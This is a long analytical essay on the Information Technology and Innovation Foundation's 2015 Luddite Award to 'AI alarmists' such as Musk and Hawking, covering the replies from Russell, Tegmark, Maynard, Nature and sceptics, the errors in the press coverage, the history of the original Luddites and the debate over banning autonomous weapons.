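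Not all of Wiener's examples support fears of extinction, though. The bottle maker loses his factory, and other manufacturers learn from his mistake. Ordinary trial and error can correct most badly specified machines in this way. The war machine is different because people have put it in charge of weapons that could destroy humanity before anyone can correct the mistake. Hawking's warning also assumes that a machine could acquire that sort of power without people giving it, which Wiener's article doesn't establish.

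Citing famous names shows that the worry began inside the discipline, though it proves little about whether the danger is real. In January 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, gave Russell a $25,000 prize for his work on "provably beneficial AI" and his part in creating the field of AI safety. AAAI's *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025) lists Turing, Wiener and Bostrom among those who had noted the problem he worked on.

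### Maynard and responsible innovation

Andrew Maynard answered ITIF a day before Russell and Tegmark did, and from a different discipline. He taught at Arizona State University's School for the Future of Innovation in Society, where researchers study how new technologies go wrong and how people might anticipate it. The Conversation, a website on which academics write for the public, carried his article on 23 December 2015 under the headline *If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in!*

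Maynard (2015), in an article Phys.org republished as *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite*, agreed with ITIF's main economic premise that innovation drives growth and prosperity. But he thought ITIF missed "by a mile" the importance of innovating responsibly.

Maynard's evidence came from history. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2002) catalogued products, including asbestos and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs, that harmed people or the environment after warnings were ignored. A second volume followed in 2013. On this view, foresight allows society to benefit from its investment in technology. An industry that ignores a warning may grow quickly for decades and then have to pay for the illness and clean-up, when its product is already throughout schools and office buildings. Maynard added that a complex system is likely to look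 great "right up to the moment it fails".

He thought the difficulty was growing because AI, robotics, gene editing and networked devices were developing together, and nobody could predict their combined effects. He cited as a model a summit on human gene editing that the American, Chinese and British academies of science had held that month. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to make heritable changes to human embryos for clinical use until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Few people would call the academies neo-Luddite, yet they had asked for a halt to one application of a promising technology, which was more than Musk or Hawking had asked for in the remarks ITIF complained about.

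The history is less conclusive than Maynard made it sound. He chose cases in which the warnings had proved right, so they don't show how often warnings prove wrong. Early critics of asbestos could also point to sick workers, while nobody in 2015 could point to a victim of superintelligence. ITIF might have replied that Maynard's rule would slow down many harmless inventions to catch a few harmful ones. Neither Maynard nor Atkinson estimated how much harm his own approach would do.

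But Maynard's argument doesn't require AI to be especially dangerous, only that warning early is easier than correcting problems late. He was also the only defender who criticised Musk for trusting technology too much. Musk had responded to his own fears by helping to launch OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory. Maynard observed that this would in effect speed up AI in the hope that more participants would make it more responsible. He thought it showed that Musk still believed technology's problems could be fixed with more technology.

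Maynard returned to the award in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In The Conversation's *What's a Luddite*, he wrote that Musk and Gates had rejected the belief that all technological advances are ultimately good for society, but had not rejected technology itself.

### The Nature editorial

The science journal Nature joined the dispute on 26 April 2016 with an editorial, *Anticipating artificial intelligence* (2016). In *Artificial concerns*, a report for the bioethics news site BioEdge, Symons (2016) described the editorial as a "scathing critique" of ITIF and a defence of legitimate concerns about AI.

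Nature's editors wrote briefly about an extreme scenario in which machines that outperformed humans across the board might improve themselves beyond our control and have interests at odds with ours. They said this "cannot be discounted", but that it was misleading to assume everyone concerned about AI was worried about it. They then turned to harms that narrow systems could cause. Few people had foreseen that the internet would make mass surveillance possible, and AI could make it more widespread and powerful. Cities and industries that came to depend on AI would be open to cyberattack, and drones might make lethal decisions on their own. In the passage Symons quoted, the editors also feared permanent mass unemployment and greater inequality that would fall hardest "along lines of class, race and gender".

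Russell and Tegmark had argued that it was sensible to prepare for superhuman machines, so their case depended on taking a distant and uncertain event seriously. The editors' case did not depend on superintelligence being possible. Atkinson's reply that it was premature to worry did not answer their case, because police forces and employers were already buying the systems in question.

However, the editorial defended a larger group than ITIF had attacked. The winning entry covered only people who warned of an AI apocalypse, not an economist worried about factory jobs. The editorial's support for Musk and Hawking was also weaker than it might seem, since a risk of surveillance does not support a claim about the end of the human race.

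Still, the editors' concerns conflicted with two of ITIF's other nominations for 2015: states that limited automatic licence plate readers, which record where people drive, and advocates of a ban on killer robots. Both were trying to restrain uses of technology that the editors had described as immediate risks. Here ITIF was objecting to restrictions that governments had passed or might pass, so the dispute was not about science fiction.

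### Scholars who doubted the danger

Many academics agreed with ITIF that superintelligence was nothing to fear. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford, where Bostrom also taught, published *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* in the Financial Times six days after the award. Without mentioning the prize, he called anxieties about superintelligent machines "scientifically unjustified" (Floridi, 2016).

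Floridi argued that Watson and the chess computer Deep Blue had no understanding, consciousness or intuition, and were less intelligent than a mouse. Predictions of superintelligence often relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors in a computer doubles about every two years. Floridi pointed out that this measures computing power, and that a faster chip would not enable a robot vacuum cleaner to book a holiday. He thought machines succeed because people adapt the world to them, as carmakers do when they arrange a factory around its robots. He argued that this kind of progress does not lead to full AI, and compared it to climbing a tree to reach the moon.

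To illustrate machines' lack of understanding, Floridi cited a 2015 competition for conversational programs. A judge said that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. One of the prize-winning programs answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Chatbots now handle such questions easily, so the example is out of date. Floridi could reply that they do so without understanding anything, but that would not answer Bostrom, whose argument does not depend on a machine having an inner life, just as Wiener's example of the bottle factory did not depend on the factory understanding bottles.

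Floridi's conclusion also differed from Atkinson's. He wrote that "humans, and not smart machines, are the problem", and saw a serious risk that people would misuse smart technologies to the detriment of "both the species and the planet". He wanted attention to shift from science fiction to mistakes in design and use, a position closer to that of Nature's editors than to that of Atkinson's think tank, which wanted to accelerate AI.

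Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, held a similar position. In *Artificial intelligence can scientists stop negative outcomes*, she said she disliked talk of AI taking over because she thought it wrong to see AI as something alien. She thought the question was whether people could keep regulating themselves, AI included, well enough to avoid serious damage, and that they had done "pretty well" so far.

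The philosopher Nicholas Agar came closer to ITIF's position. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, he separated unsolved problems that we can reasonably expect to solve from those that we can't, and he put unfriendly superintelligence in the first group. He accepted that some existential threat remained, but thought that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. This is a more careful version of Atkinson's argument. Its weak point is that we can reasonably expect a solution only if somebody is working on the problem, and in 2015 the people asking for money to do that work were the ones ITIF called alarmists.

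Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was the best-known critic of the warnings among AI researchers. He had answered Musk and Hawking a year before the nominations. *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a post by the University of Washington's computer science department, quoted his view that the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared the fear that AI would pursue its own purposes to a fear that a calculator would start making its own calculations. He also noted that programs at the time could not pass a science test for ten-year-olds.

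The calculator comparison is a valid objection to the fear of machines that develop their own desires, as film villains do, but it doesn't apply to the machine that Wiener and Bostrom described, which pursues exactly the purpose its makers gave it.

Etzioni kept up the argument after the award. In March 2016 he arranged for 193 distinguished AI researchers to be asked when they expected superintelligence, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. AI2's *Oren Etzioni* lists an article he wrote that May, *Killer robots won't doom humanity–but our fears of AI might*, whose headline resembles ITIF's argument.

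No AI researcher seems to have publicly endorsed the award itself. The closest example is a news headline shared by the futurist Lifeboat Foundation, *Why Elon Musk's Luddite Award is making Seattle researchers say 'I told*, which described researchers in Seattle as saying "I told you so". That suggests they were satisfied to see the warnings mocked, but not quite that they approved of the prize. Brooks and Schank helped Atkinson with his later report on AI, but that did not commit them to calling Hawking an ally of the Luddites. Open criticism of the prize is easier to find. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called ITIF's labelling a dishonest way of curtailing debate and treated the hazard of AI escaping human control as at least plausible.

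### The winners' silence

Musk, Hawking, Gates and Bostrom seem not to have replied publicly to the award. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking win 'Luddite of*, reported the result for the Independent on the day ITIF announced it and quoted only Atkinson. Patel's article for the news site Inverse, *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'*, also had no comment from the winners. When the nominations came out in December, Price had quoted an older television interview in which Musk said of AI that "there are some scary outcomes" and that people should try to make sure the outcomes were good.

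The award's recipients did not reply, perhaps because they thought a mock prize not worth answering, so other people wrote the defence and defended what they themselves cared about. Russell and Tegmark defended a research programme, Maynard defended the habit of asking what could go wrong, and Nature's editors defended a set of social concerns that Musk had hardly raised. None of them tried to justify Musk's phrase about "summoning the demon".

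## How the press reported it

At least twelve outlets covered the nominations for ITIF's prize in the last days of December 2015, and nine covered the result on 19 and 20 January 2016. They ranged from national newspapers to sites for car enthusiasts and factory engineers. Most of the writers worked from ITIF's press releases, and few seem to have interviewed anyone.

### The nominations

The earliest reports mostly repeated the press release. The Kurzweil Library carried it on 21 December, as did Investor's Business Daily. A reader copied the Investor's Business Daily story to a chatbot forum under the title *luddite awards*. IBTimes UK, the British edition of International Business Times, set out ITIF's reasons at length alongside Hawking's warning, and offered no opinion on either. It left out the estimate of a century in Atkinson's forecast about fully autonomous machines, and said only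 that such machines were a long way off.

Other writers took Musk's side. VentureBeat's *Tech policy group brands Elon Musk a Luddite* treated the nomination as a sign of how hard-line "tech orthodoxy" had become in the United States, where anyone who hinted at restricting technology companies was cast as an enemy of the future. It blamed a "tech-libertarian mindset", although ITIF is an odd example, since it lobbies for more government spending on research. Blum's *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, on the news site Inverse, argued that no plausible definition of a Luddite could cover an industrialist like Musk, and accused ITIF of "trolling the science press". The accusation has some merit, because ITIF created the prize to draw attention to ideas it disliked, and nominating famous people attracts more attention than nominating paper manufacturers.

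Gizmodo Australia published the most detailed response of any news outlet. It accepted most of ITIF's list but thought the think tank had "gone too far" in calling people neo-Luddites for worrying about AI. It argued that Atkinson's fears about funding were overstated, given the billions going into AI research, and that it was not too early to think about the risks when human survival might be at stake. On autonomous weapons, it conceded that robots might save soldiers' lives, but it doubted that a machine could tell a fighter from a civilian and pointed out that an enemy would eventually build the same machines. The second objection is stronger because better software would not resolve it.

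Many of the December stories mentioned OpenAI, which ITIF had left out. Musk and others had announced it on 11 December, ten days before the nominations, with pledges of $1 billion and the stated aim of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. The Kurzweil Library and Gizmodo Australia both remarked on the omission, though ITIF may have finished its report before the announcement. Reporters found it hard to see how a man who had just backed an AI laboratory could be an enemy of AI. This is a good objection to the word "Luddite" but a weaker answer to Atkinson's complaint, since someone can fund AI research and still frighten the public about it.

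### The result

Several outlets quoted Atkinson's denial that Musk and Hawking were personally Luddites but still named the two men as winners in their headlines. The blog Buztrend ran the boldest headline, *Elon Musk Named World's Leading Luddite (Yes, You Read That Right)* (2016), above a copy of an article by the journalist Tess Townsend that reports the denial further down.

Some outlets again added little to what ITIF gave them. IoT Now, a trade site, reprinted the release almost word for word and changed "demonizing" to the British spelling. *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk win 2015 Luddite Award*, in the London business newspaper City AM, mostly relayed Atkinson's remarks but also quoted Hawking on why a very capable machine might be dangerous.

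The most careful account appeared in the American edition of International Business Times, IBTimes UK's parent. *AI Alarmists Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk Win 2015 Luddite Award* described the two men as members of a "loose coalition", ITIF's phrase. It also distinguished between the two open letters of 2015 and quoted Atkinson's admission that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in AI research.

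Townsend challenged Atkinson's claim that faster AI development would create jobs and raise wages. She cited researchers at the consulting firm McKinsey and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who expected AI to destroy a large share of human jobs, at least at first. Most other critics defended Musk's character or the case for caution, and did not address ITIF's economic claims.

Patel, also writing for Inverse, agreed with ITIF more than his colleague had. He saw no reason in the AI of the time to expect an apocalypse, and thought that predicting one fed public fear. But he also thought people should discuss the danger early, and that calling someone a Luddite hindered that discussion. He considered the other nine nominees more deserving of the award.

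### What the reports got wrong

Much of the press named individuals as the winners, although ITIF had given the award to a category of people. In December, International Business Times UK called Gates, Musk and Hawking a "trio". In January it reported that Musk and Hawking, "the pair", had "jointly won", then added that ITIF had also included Gates. Patel opened his article by naming Musk, Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as the winners. In the next paragraph he corrected himself with the word "Technically" and quoted ITIF's description of the coalition.

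ITIF's press releases mention neither Gates nor Wozniak. The outlets that included Gates had a basis for it, since the Future of Life Institute wrote that ITIF had called him out by name in its report. Wozniak had signed the open letter against autonomous weapons. Patel believed the award referred to that letter and evidently took Wozniak's name from its list of signatories.

Blum also reported that Musk and Hawking headed the "alarmists" category for having signed the weapons letter in July. Autoblog's *For some reason Elon Musk was named a Luddite this year* (2015) combined two letters into one, with the thousand signatures of the weapons letter and the warnings of a January letter about keeping AI safe. ITIF's press releases mention no letter. ITIF had nominated the campaign against autonomous weapons separately, but the campaign did not win. Gizmodo Australia linked the January letter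 to the "alarmists" and the July letter to the weapons campaign.

The Independent added to the confusion. In December, its *Tesla and SpaceX CEO Elon Musk unexpectedly nominated* (2015) correctly placed Musk in the "alarmists" category. Four weeks later, in January, Bolton wrote in the same newspaper that Musk and Hawking "weren't directly named as nominees" and that ITIF had made a "veiled reference" to the people who signed the weapons letter. ITIF had named both men in the first item of its announcement and Hawking again in the second. Bolton may have relied on the web page for ITIF's report, which lists the ten nominations as short headings without names.

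Bolton also wrote that the weapons letter warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators, but the letter was about an arms race and does not discuss superintelligence. He wrote, too, that Atkinson had pointed out the irony of honouring the man who created OpenAI. Atkinson did call Musk's place among the winners ironic, but Bolton added the OpenAI example himself. ITIF's announcement mentions Musk's investment in AI research but not OpenAI.

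ITIF said the alarmists had stirred up fear "in 2015", but the best-known remarks dated from 2014. Journalists probably cited a letter because the letters were the most prominent thing Musk and Hawking had done together in 2015. Two outlets instead gave the remarks a later date. International Business Times UK dated Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons to 2015, and the technology site Fudzilla wrote that Hawking had given his BBC warning "this year".

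Fudzilla's *Gates, Hawking, Musk are Luddites of 2016* (2015) repeats several sentences from IBTimes UK nearly word for word and leaves out the same estimate of a century. Its headline, published on Christmas Eve, declared the three men winners almost four weeks before the vote ended and gave the wrong year. The writer also added jokes to ITIF's list, including people who fear that solar panels will suck the sun dry. Allen's *Elon Musk Nominated for Luddite Award Over "Alarmist" Views on AI*, on the hardware site eTeknix, misspells ITIF as "IFIT" when introducing a passage from its report. Price had made the same mistake beside the same passage in the Guardian, which suggests that Allen took the passage from there.

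The worst misreading concerned Musk's money. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Innovation Group Nominates Elon Musk for '2015 Luddite of The Year Award'* said ITIF had called Musk an alarmist for pledging $1 billion "to prevent the proliferation of autonomous robots". The $1 billion was the joint pledge to OpenAI, which was to build AI, and ITIF had not mentioned it. White's January story for the foundation, *Elon Musk And Stephen Hawking Win 2015 Luddite Award*, called it a pledge "to make robots that won't hurt people". It also said that Hawking had signed an "AI-safety pledge" and that this made him a Luddite in ITIF's eyes. A reader would conclude that ITIF gave the prize for funding or supporting safe AI, but Atkinson had credited Musk for spending on safety and objected to his speeches.

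The same two stories misreported the previous year's prize. The December story named the National Rifle Association and the French government as winners, but both were only nominees. The January story listed the four states that restricted Tesla's sales as nominees, when they had won. ITIF is partly to blame, because its January 2015 announcement called the whole list of ten its "Luddite Awards" and put the word "winner" in quotation marks.

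The strangest headline appeared on Control Global, a magazine site for engineers who run automated plants: *Scientists rank the 10 most overhyped AI nightmare scenarios* (2016). No scientists had ranked anything, ITIF had presented its list in no particular order, and eight of the ten items had nothing to do with AI. The line under the headline read "ten artificial intelligence alarmists". The article itself reproduced ITIF's list accurately, including the item on red light cameras, so the headline writer had probably not read much of it.

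Most of these mistakes, such as the one about whether Wozniak won the mock prize, did little harm. The errors about the weapons letter and the money were more serious, because they made it look as though ITIF had given people the prize for wanting to ban killer robots or fund safe AI. Readers who relied on those reports would have thought the think tank's position more extreme, and easier to dismiss, than it was.

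### Why the story travelled

The Guardian rarely covers a think tank's year-end list, but it covered this one because ITIF's choices included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Musk made electric cars and rockets, and Hawking was probably the most famous living scientist, so a headline calling either of them a Luddite was funny without further explanation. Even Autoblog ran the story, though its readers had no particular reason to care about AI policy.

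On 21 December, the day ITIF announced the nominations, SpaceX happened to launch a rocket and land it safely. Price, Allen and Maynard all began their articles with the landing, and the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's reply also mentioned the rocket. Sites in other countries republished Maynard's article, which defended Musk. One of them, the South African site TechCentral, ran it on 29 December as The Conversation's *If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in* (2015).

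The coverage centered on Musk. Many outlets printed all ten of ITIF's nominations, but hardly any discussed the paper industry's opposition to electronic labels or Wyoming's treatment of citizen science. Atkinson had wanted policymakers to see a pattern across all ten cases, but most readers mainly learned of a quarrel over whether Musk liked technology.

### Publicity for the warnings

To explain the prize, reporters quoted what the winners had said. Allen reproduced the Twitter post in which Musk recommended Bostrom's book. IBTimes UK quoted Hawking's BBC interview. The Daily Caller News Foundation, in both of its stories, quoted an answer Hawking had given on Reddit, where he said the danger was AI's competence, not malice. He said that someone who builds a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants, and that humanity should avoid being in the ants' position.

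This summarizes Bostrom's argument much better than ITIF's report does. Some readers therefore got a calm account of the warning from an article about an award for alarmism. If Atkinson was right that such warnings frighten people and weaken support for research, his award made the problem slightly worse by publicizing one.

The coverage probably had little effect. By December 2015 Musk's and Hawking's remarks had been circulating for a year, and many readers would already have heard them. The same articles usually included Atkinson's answer, so ITIF gained an audience too. There are no figures on how many people read the stories or what they thought afterwards.

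In an essay of 25 February 2016 in ACM Ubiquity, the technology writer Lewis Perelman wrote that the awards "so far have garnered little attention" and were at best ineffective. He compared them with the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave out monthly from 1975 to 1988 for wasteful public spending. The Washington Post once called those awards the most successful public relations device in politics. Proxmire often targeted government-funded research, and critics said he made scientists afraid to take risks. Perelman thought it ironic that a think tank devoted to innovation had copied Proxmire.

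About twenty news stories covered the award, but most were short, several were copies or reprints, and nearly all appeared within a few days of a press release. Compared with the Golden Fleece, Perelman was right that the prize would not catch on. Proxmire could give his award every month and vote on the budgets he mocked, whereas ITIF had an online poll once a year. Perelman expected that if the prize did catch on, opponents would start "Frankenstein Awards" for enthusiasts who ignored the dangers of their inventions, and the argument would get angrier without improving.

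A few commentators, including the editors of Nature, returned to the subject that spring. *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing*, an April 2016 commentary by the essayist Julie Wittes Schlack for the Boston public radio station WBUR, began with another SpaceX landing, this time on a platform at sea. Schlack admitted that she knew almost nothing about AI, but she was alarmed that the belligerence of American politics was entering scientific debate. She accused Atkinson of trying to shut down discussion of what new technologies might do.

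Her main example was nuclear power. Some scientists had doubted from the start that it would be safe and cheap, and she argued that their doubts had kept research on renewable energy going, so caution had produced innovation. The example is awkward because ITIF could reply that fear of nuclear power also held back a source of electricity that emits very little carbon. She was also slightly wrong about the list. She wrote that Atkinson objected to people who worried about the privacy risks of radio chips in credit cards, but ITIF's complaint was about driver's licences.

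### Later retellings

In May 2023, the business magazine Fortune republished Maynard's article from that year on the word "Luddite" as *Afraid you'll lose your job to ChatGPT?*. He recalled that Hawking, Musk and Gates had been "jointly nominated" for a Luddite Award in December 2015 for "raising concerns" about AI. His account is correct in outline, but he didn't mention the vote or that the "alarmists" had won. "Raising concerns" is also milder than ITIF's charge that they had stirred up "fear and hysteria".

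"Luddite" has remained in use as an insult. NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026) reported in June that David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, had told a business podcast that the fear of AI destroying jobs was "a Luddite idea". He was talking about unemployment, whereas ITIF had given its 2015 prize for warnings of human extinction. His criticism was closer to ITIF's 2014 nomination of the media and pundits who claimed that robots were killing jobs.

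## Whether "Luddite" was the right word

In their reply for the Future of Life Institute, Russell and Tegmark wrote that if Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning". The word's earlier meaning is less clear. The textile workers who first used the name wanted something rather different from what ITIF assumed, and ITIF's own definition fits some of its nominees much better than others.

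### The Luddites of 1811 to 1816

The raids began around Nottingham in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and the north-west of England over the next few years. Mill owners shot at the raiders, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent in soldiers. The courts hanged some members of the movement and transported others overseas.

The British historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, complained that even specialists still misunderstood the raids, which he called "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799, so workers could not legally negotiate as a group for better pay. But they could break the stocking frames, the hand-operated machines on which Nottinghamshire knitters made hosiery, and an employer who lost several frames had a reason to give way. According to Macmillan's textbook feature *The English Luddites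 and Machine Breaking*, the Luddites also wanted minimum wages, lower prices and an end to the hiring of workers who had not served an apprenticeship.

In one of their songs, the Luddites demanded "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price". Full-fashioned stockings were knitted to the shape of the leg, while cheap ones were cut from a wide piece of knitted cloth and sewn together. Knitters made both on stocking frames, which were not new in 1811. They objected to the goods some employers produced on the frames and to the low pay, and the raiders often spared the frames of masters who kept to the old rates.

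E. P. Thompson wrote in *The Making of the English Working Class* that the issue was the capitalist's "freedom" to "destroy the customs of the trade", whether by new machines, factories or wage cuts. The popular meaning of "Luddite" does have some basis, though. In Yorkshire the raiders were skilled finishers of woollen cloth who wanted to keep out a particular machine that did their job. But even they objected to losing their living and had no general theory about technology.

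Ned Ludd, the Luddites' supposed leader, probably never existed. In the legend, he was a weaver from a village near Leicester who smashed two knitting frames in 1779, after someone whipped him for idleness or local boys taunted him. The story goes back to a Nottingham newspaper of December 1811, when the raids were already under way, and no independent source confirms it. In a local history from the same year, a boy called Ludlam instead takes a hammer to his needles because his father told him to straighten them. The Luddites signed threatening letters with Ludd's name, which hid their identities.

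ITIF (2015) mistook Ludd for a real Englishman who led a movement to destroy mechanised looms because he feared the Industrial Revolution would "ruin his way of life". Lewis Perelman, one of the prize's harshest critics, made the same mistake in ACM Ubiquity. ITIF was right about the fear, but when it announced the 2015 nominees, Atkinson added that Ludd wanted to "halt industrial progress", which the knitters didn't ask for. In its summary of the first list, ITIF also complained that neo-Luddites want a world where "losers from innovation are few". The original Luddites would probably have accepted that description, since they expected innovation to hurt them.

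People can still use the word in its modern sense. Maynard, in the article that Fortune (2023) republished, pointed out that people now call themselves Luddites because they can't work out how to send an emoji. But ITIF invoked Ned Ludd by name, and that comparison doesn't fit Musk, because he owns factories and the Luddites' quarrel was with factory owners. Hawking came a little closer to the Luddites' concerns. In the same 2015 Reddit question-and-answer session in which he talked about ants, he said that most people could end up very poor if the owners of machines managed to prevent the sharing of wealth. Nottingham's knitters would have understood that worry, but ITIF gave the award for warnings about extinction.

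### ITIF's definition and the two letters

Price quoted ITIF's definition of a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". This is a workable test. It doesn't depend on whether a person owns a smartphone or builds rockets. The common defence that Musk is an innovator therefore doesn't address it, because an inventor can try to hold back somebody else's invention. But the test only covers people who seek delay, so applying it to the nominees requires looking at what they asked for.

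The remarks ITIF complained about were mainly warnings and proposed little. Musk came closest to a proposal in the October 2014 talk where he mentioned the demon, saying he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight of AI. Whether oversight slows a technology depends on what the overseers do. Musk and Hawking made their actual requests in the two open letters they signed, which FLI published in 2015.

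The Future of Life Institute's January letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and optimistic. It begins with twenty years of progress in speech recognition, translation and self-driving vehicles, and predicts a "virtuous cycle" in which small improvements become worth large sums and so attract more research money. It calls the potential benefits "huge" and an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". It then recommends more research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." An attached document gives examples of such research, drawn from economics, law and computer security as well as AI.

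The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to stop or delay anything. The letter mentions only "potential pitfalls" and does not use the word "extinction". This helps explain who was willing to sign it. Calling the letter neo-Luddite would mean applying the label to most of the field's leadership. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook; the three founders of DeepMind; the chief executive of Nvidia; and Oren Etzioni, who had publicly mocked Musk's and Hawking's fears a few weeks earlier.

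The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), published in July, did call for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would cover machines such as armed quadcopters that could search for and kill people who met certain criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because a human chooses their targets. The letter said armies could deploy such weapons "within years, not decades", and it sought to prevent an arms race. By one count, the Future of Life Institute (2015) had collected 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers in AI and robotics.

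The campaign to ban the weapons clearly fits ITIF's definition, because the weapons were new, most armies did not have them, and the signatories wanted to keep it that way. ITIF's rules allowed it to nominate them, whatever one thinks of those rules. But the campaign lost to the "alarmists", whose two leading members had asked in January for more AI research. ITIF had invited readers to pick the worst nominee rather than the one that best fitted the definition, and voters may have chosen the most famous names. Anyone who disliked both AI entries also had to choose between them.

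ITIF's definition covers too much. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. The July letter cited that ban as a precedent that most physicists had supported. Those governments sought to hold back a new technology, but hardly anyone would call them Luddites. The definition has no exception for technologies that are better held back, so meeting it does not show that an opponent of a technology is wrong.

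The signatories of the July letter also shared Atkinson's fear that the public would turn against AI. Atkinson thought talk of disaster would cause this, while the signatories wrote that AI weapons might create "a major public backlash against AI that curtails its future societal benefits".

### The argument over killer robots

In a report quoted by Gizmodo Australia, ITIF argued that autonomous weapons could let armies replace soldiers with robots and so greatly reduce the risk to their own side. It added that the weapons might be programmed "to engage only known enemy combatants", which could mean fewer civilian deaths. ITIF also objected to a United Nations meeting on possible restrictions and to a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School that urged a moratorium.

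Nobody seriously disputed that robots could spare soldiers. The July letter gave this as an argument for such weapons, but also argued that they would lower "the threshold for going to battle". A government that expects to lose few soldiers has one less reason to avoid a war. Robots could therefore make each battle less deadly for the army that owns them and still increase total deaths by making battles more frequent. Neither side tried to answer the empirical question of which effect would be larger.

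The claim about civilians is harder to judge. Sauer's *Stopping Killer Robots* sets out the reasoning behind it. Soldiers sometimes shoot civilians because they are frightened, exhausted or angry, and have only a second or two to decide whether a stranger is about to kill them. A machine has none of these feelings and no instinct to save itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure. If this advantage led to fewer mistakes than soldiers make, more civilians would die under a ban.

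But a machine that waits still has to recognise its target. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that fighters on modern battlefields often try to look like civilians, that telling them apart takes human judgement, and that "it is not credible to assume a solution will be found". The laws of war also require an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage throughout the attack. By describing the enemy combatants as "known", ITIF's sentence assumes that the difficult part, identifying them, has already been done.

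Human Rights Watch also overstated its case by planning as if engineers would never solve the problem. That was rash, even though it may also have been rash in 2016 to assume they would. The better argument for a ban was that armies might deploy the weapons before anyone had solved the problem.

Atkinson returned to the subject in ITIF's August 2020 podcast *The Case for Killer Robots, With Robert Marks*. He called the campaigners the "Neo-Luddite" side and was troubled that American computer scientists had signed their petition. He said he didn't want killer robots either, if that meant robots that killed people at random, but that real ones would "follow their code". Marks, an engineer at Baylor University who had written a book in favour of such weapons, agreed with him about the Luddites.

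Some of what Marks said was awkward for ITIF's argument, though. He told Atkinson that AI had no common sense and could not understand an ambiguous headline such as "Seven Foot Doctors Sue Hospital". If so, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it to decide whether a man running from a building is a fighter. Marks also discussed the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, and asked what the operators should have done if someone had jammed their link to the drone. He doubted that it would be wise to let the drone continue by itself, and thought they might have to cancel the mission. His view is very close to what the signatories of the July letter meant by human control.

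Marks was more persuasive on enforcement. Makers of nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for, but a young man in New England had built a remotely fired armed drone for about $500. Marks concluded that no one could verify a ban, that dictators would ignore it, and that the United States should stay ahead. The signatories also thought these weapons would be easy to make, but they saw this as a reason to prevent an arms race. They wrote that weapons made without rare materials would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and would reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. The disagreement comes down to whether a ban that some countries break would still leave fewer of these weapons than no ban. It might, if the big armies pay for development and everyone else buys or copies the results.

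Russell and Tegmark's comparison with biological and chemical weapons doesn't help much here. Generals could give those up fairly easily because gas and germs drift and may harm the army that uses them. Autonomous weapons are more attractive because, as Sauer notes, not having to wait for a human command gives a tactical advantage. A country that kept its promise not to use them could therefore lose a battle to one that broke it.

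Atkinson also worried about losing military funding. The American armed forces had bought many of the first semiconductors and paid for the early internet and GPS, and he feared that innovation would suffer if people decided that the defence sector could have no part in AI. This would be a good objection to a boycott of all military research, but the July letter didn't propose one. Its signatories wrote that AI could make battlefields safer in many ways "without creating new tools for killing people".

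### "Aid and comfort"

In the ITIF announcement, Atkinson conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was a Luddite, but accused them of giving "aid and comfort" to people who were. ITIF defines Luddites by what they seek to do, so he was in effect saying that the winners had no such aim and did not belong in the category the prize was for.

The phrase "aid and comfort" comes from the law of treason. The United States Constitution requires that a traitor "adhere" to the country's enemies as well as give them aid and comfort, so someone who helps the enemy by accident is not a traitor. Atkinson dropped the part about taking sides, so his claim is only about effects and could be true of people with the best intentions.

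The claim would be true only if people who wanted to hold AI back had gained something from the warnings, such as votes, money or new members. Evidence of this might be a state legislator who quoted Hawking while cutting a university's computing budget, or a campaign against smart meters that took up AI and grew. Atkinson named no such case in his announcement. He called the neo-Luddite impulse "increasingly pervasive", but the other nominees on his list had motives unrelated to superintelligence. A taxi driver doesn't need Nick Bostrom's arguments to want the city to restrict Uber, and the paper industry opposed electronic labels because it sells paper.

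The charge also assumes that the people who received the comfort were wrong. A scientist at a drug company who reports a dangerous side effect probably encourages some people who distrust all medicine. Few would say she should have kept quiet, though they might reasonably ask her not to call the drug a demon. Atkinson had a complaint against Musk and Hawking if they were mistaken about the danger and he could show the effect of their warnings. But if they were right, the help they gave to people who wanted restraint was useful. Whether the accusation was fair therefore depends on whether AI is dangerous, and the label "Luddite" made it easy to skip that question.

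None of this refutes Atkinson's complaint about tone. But the ordinary word for someone who frightens people more than the evidence warrants is "alarmist", which ITIF was already using.

### Loeb and Perelman on the prize itself

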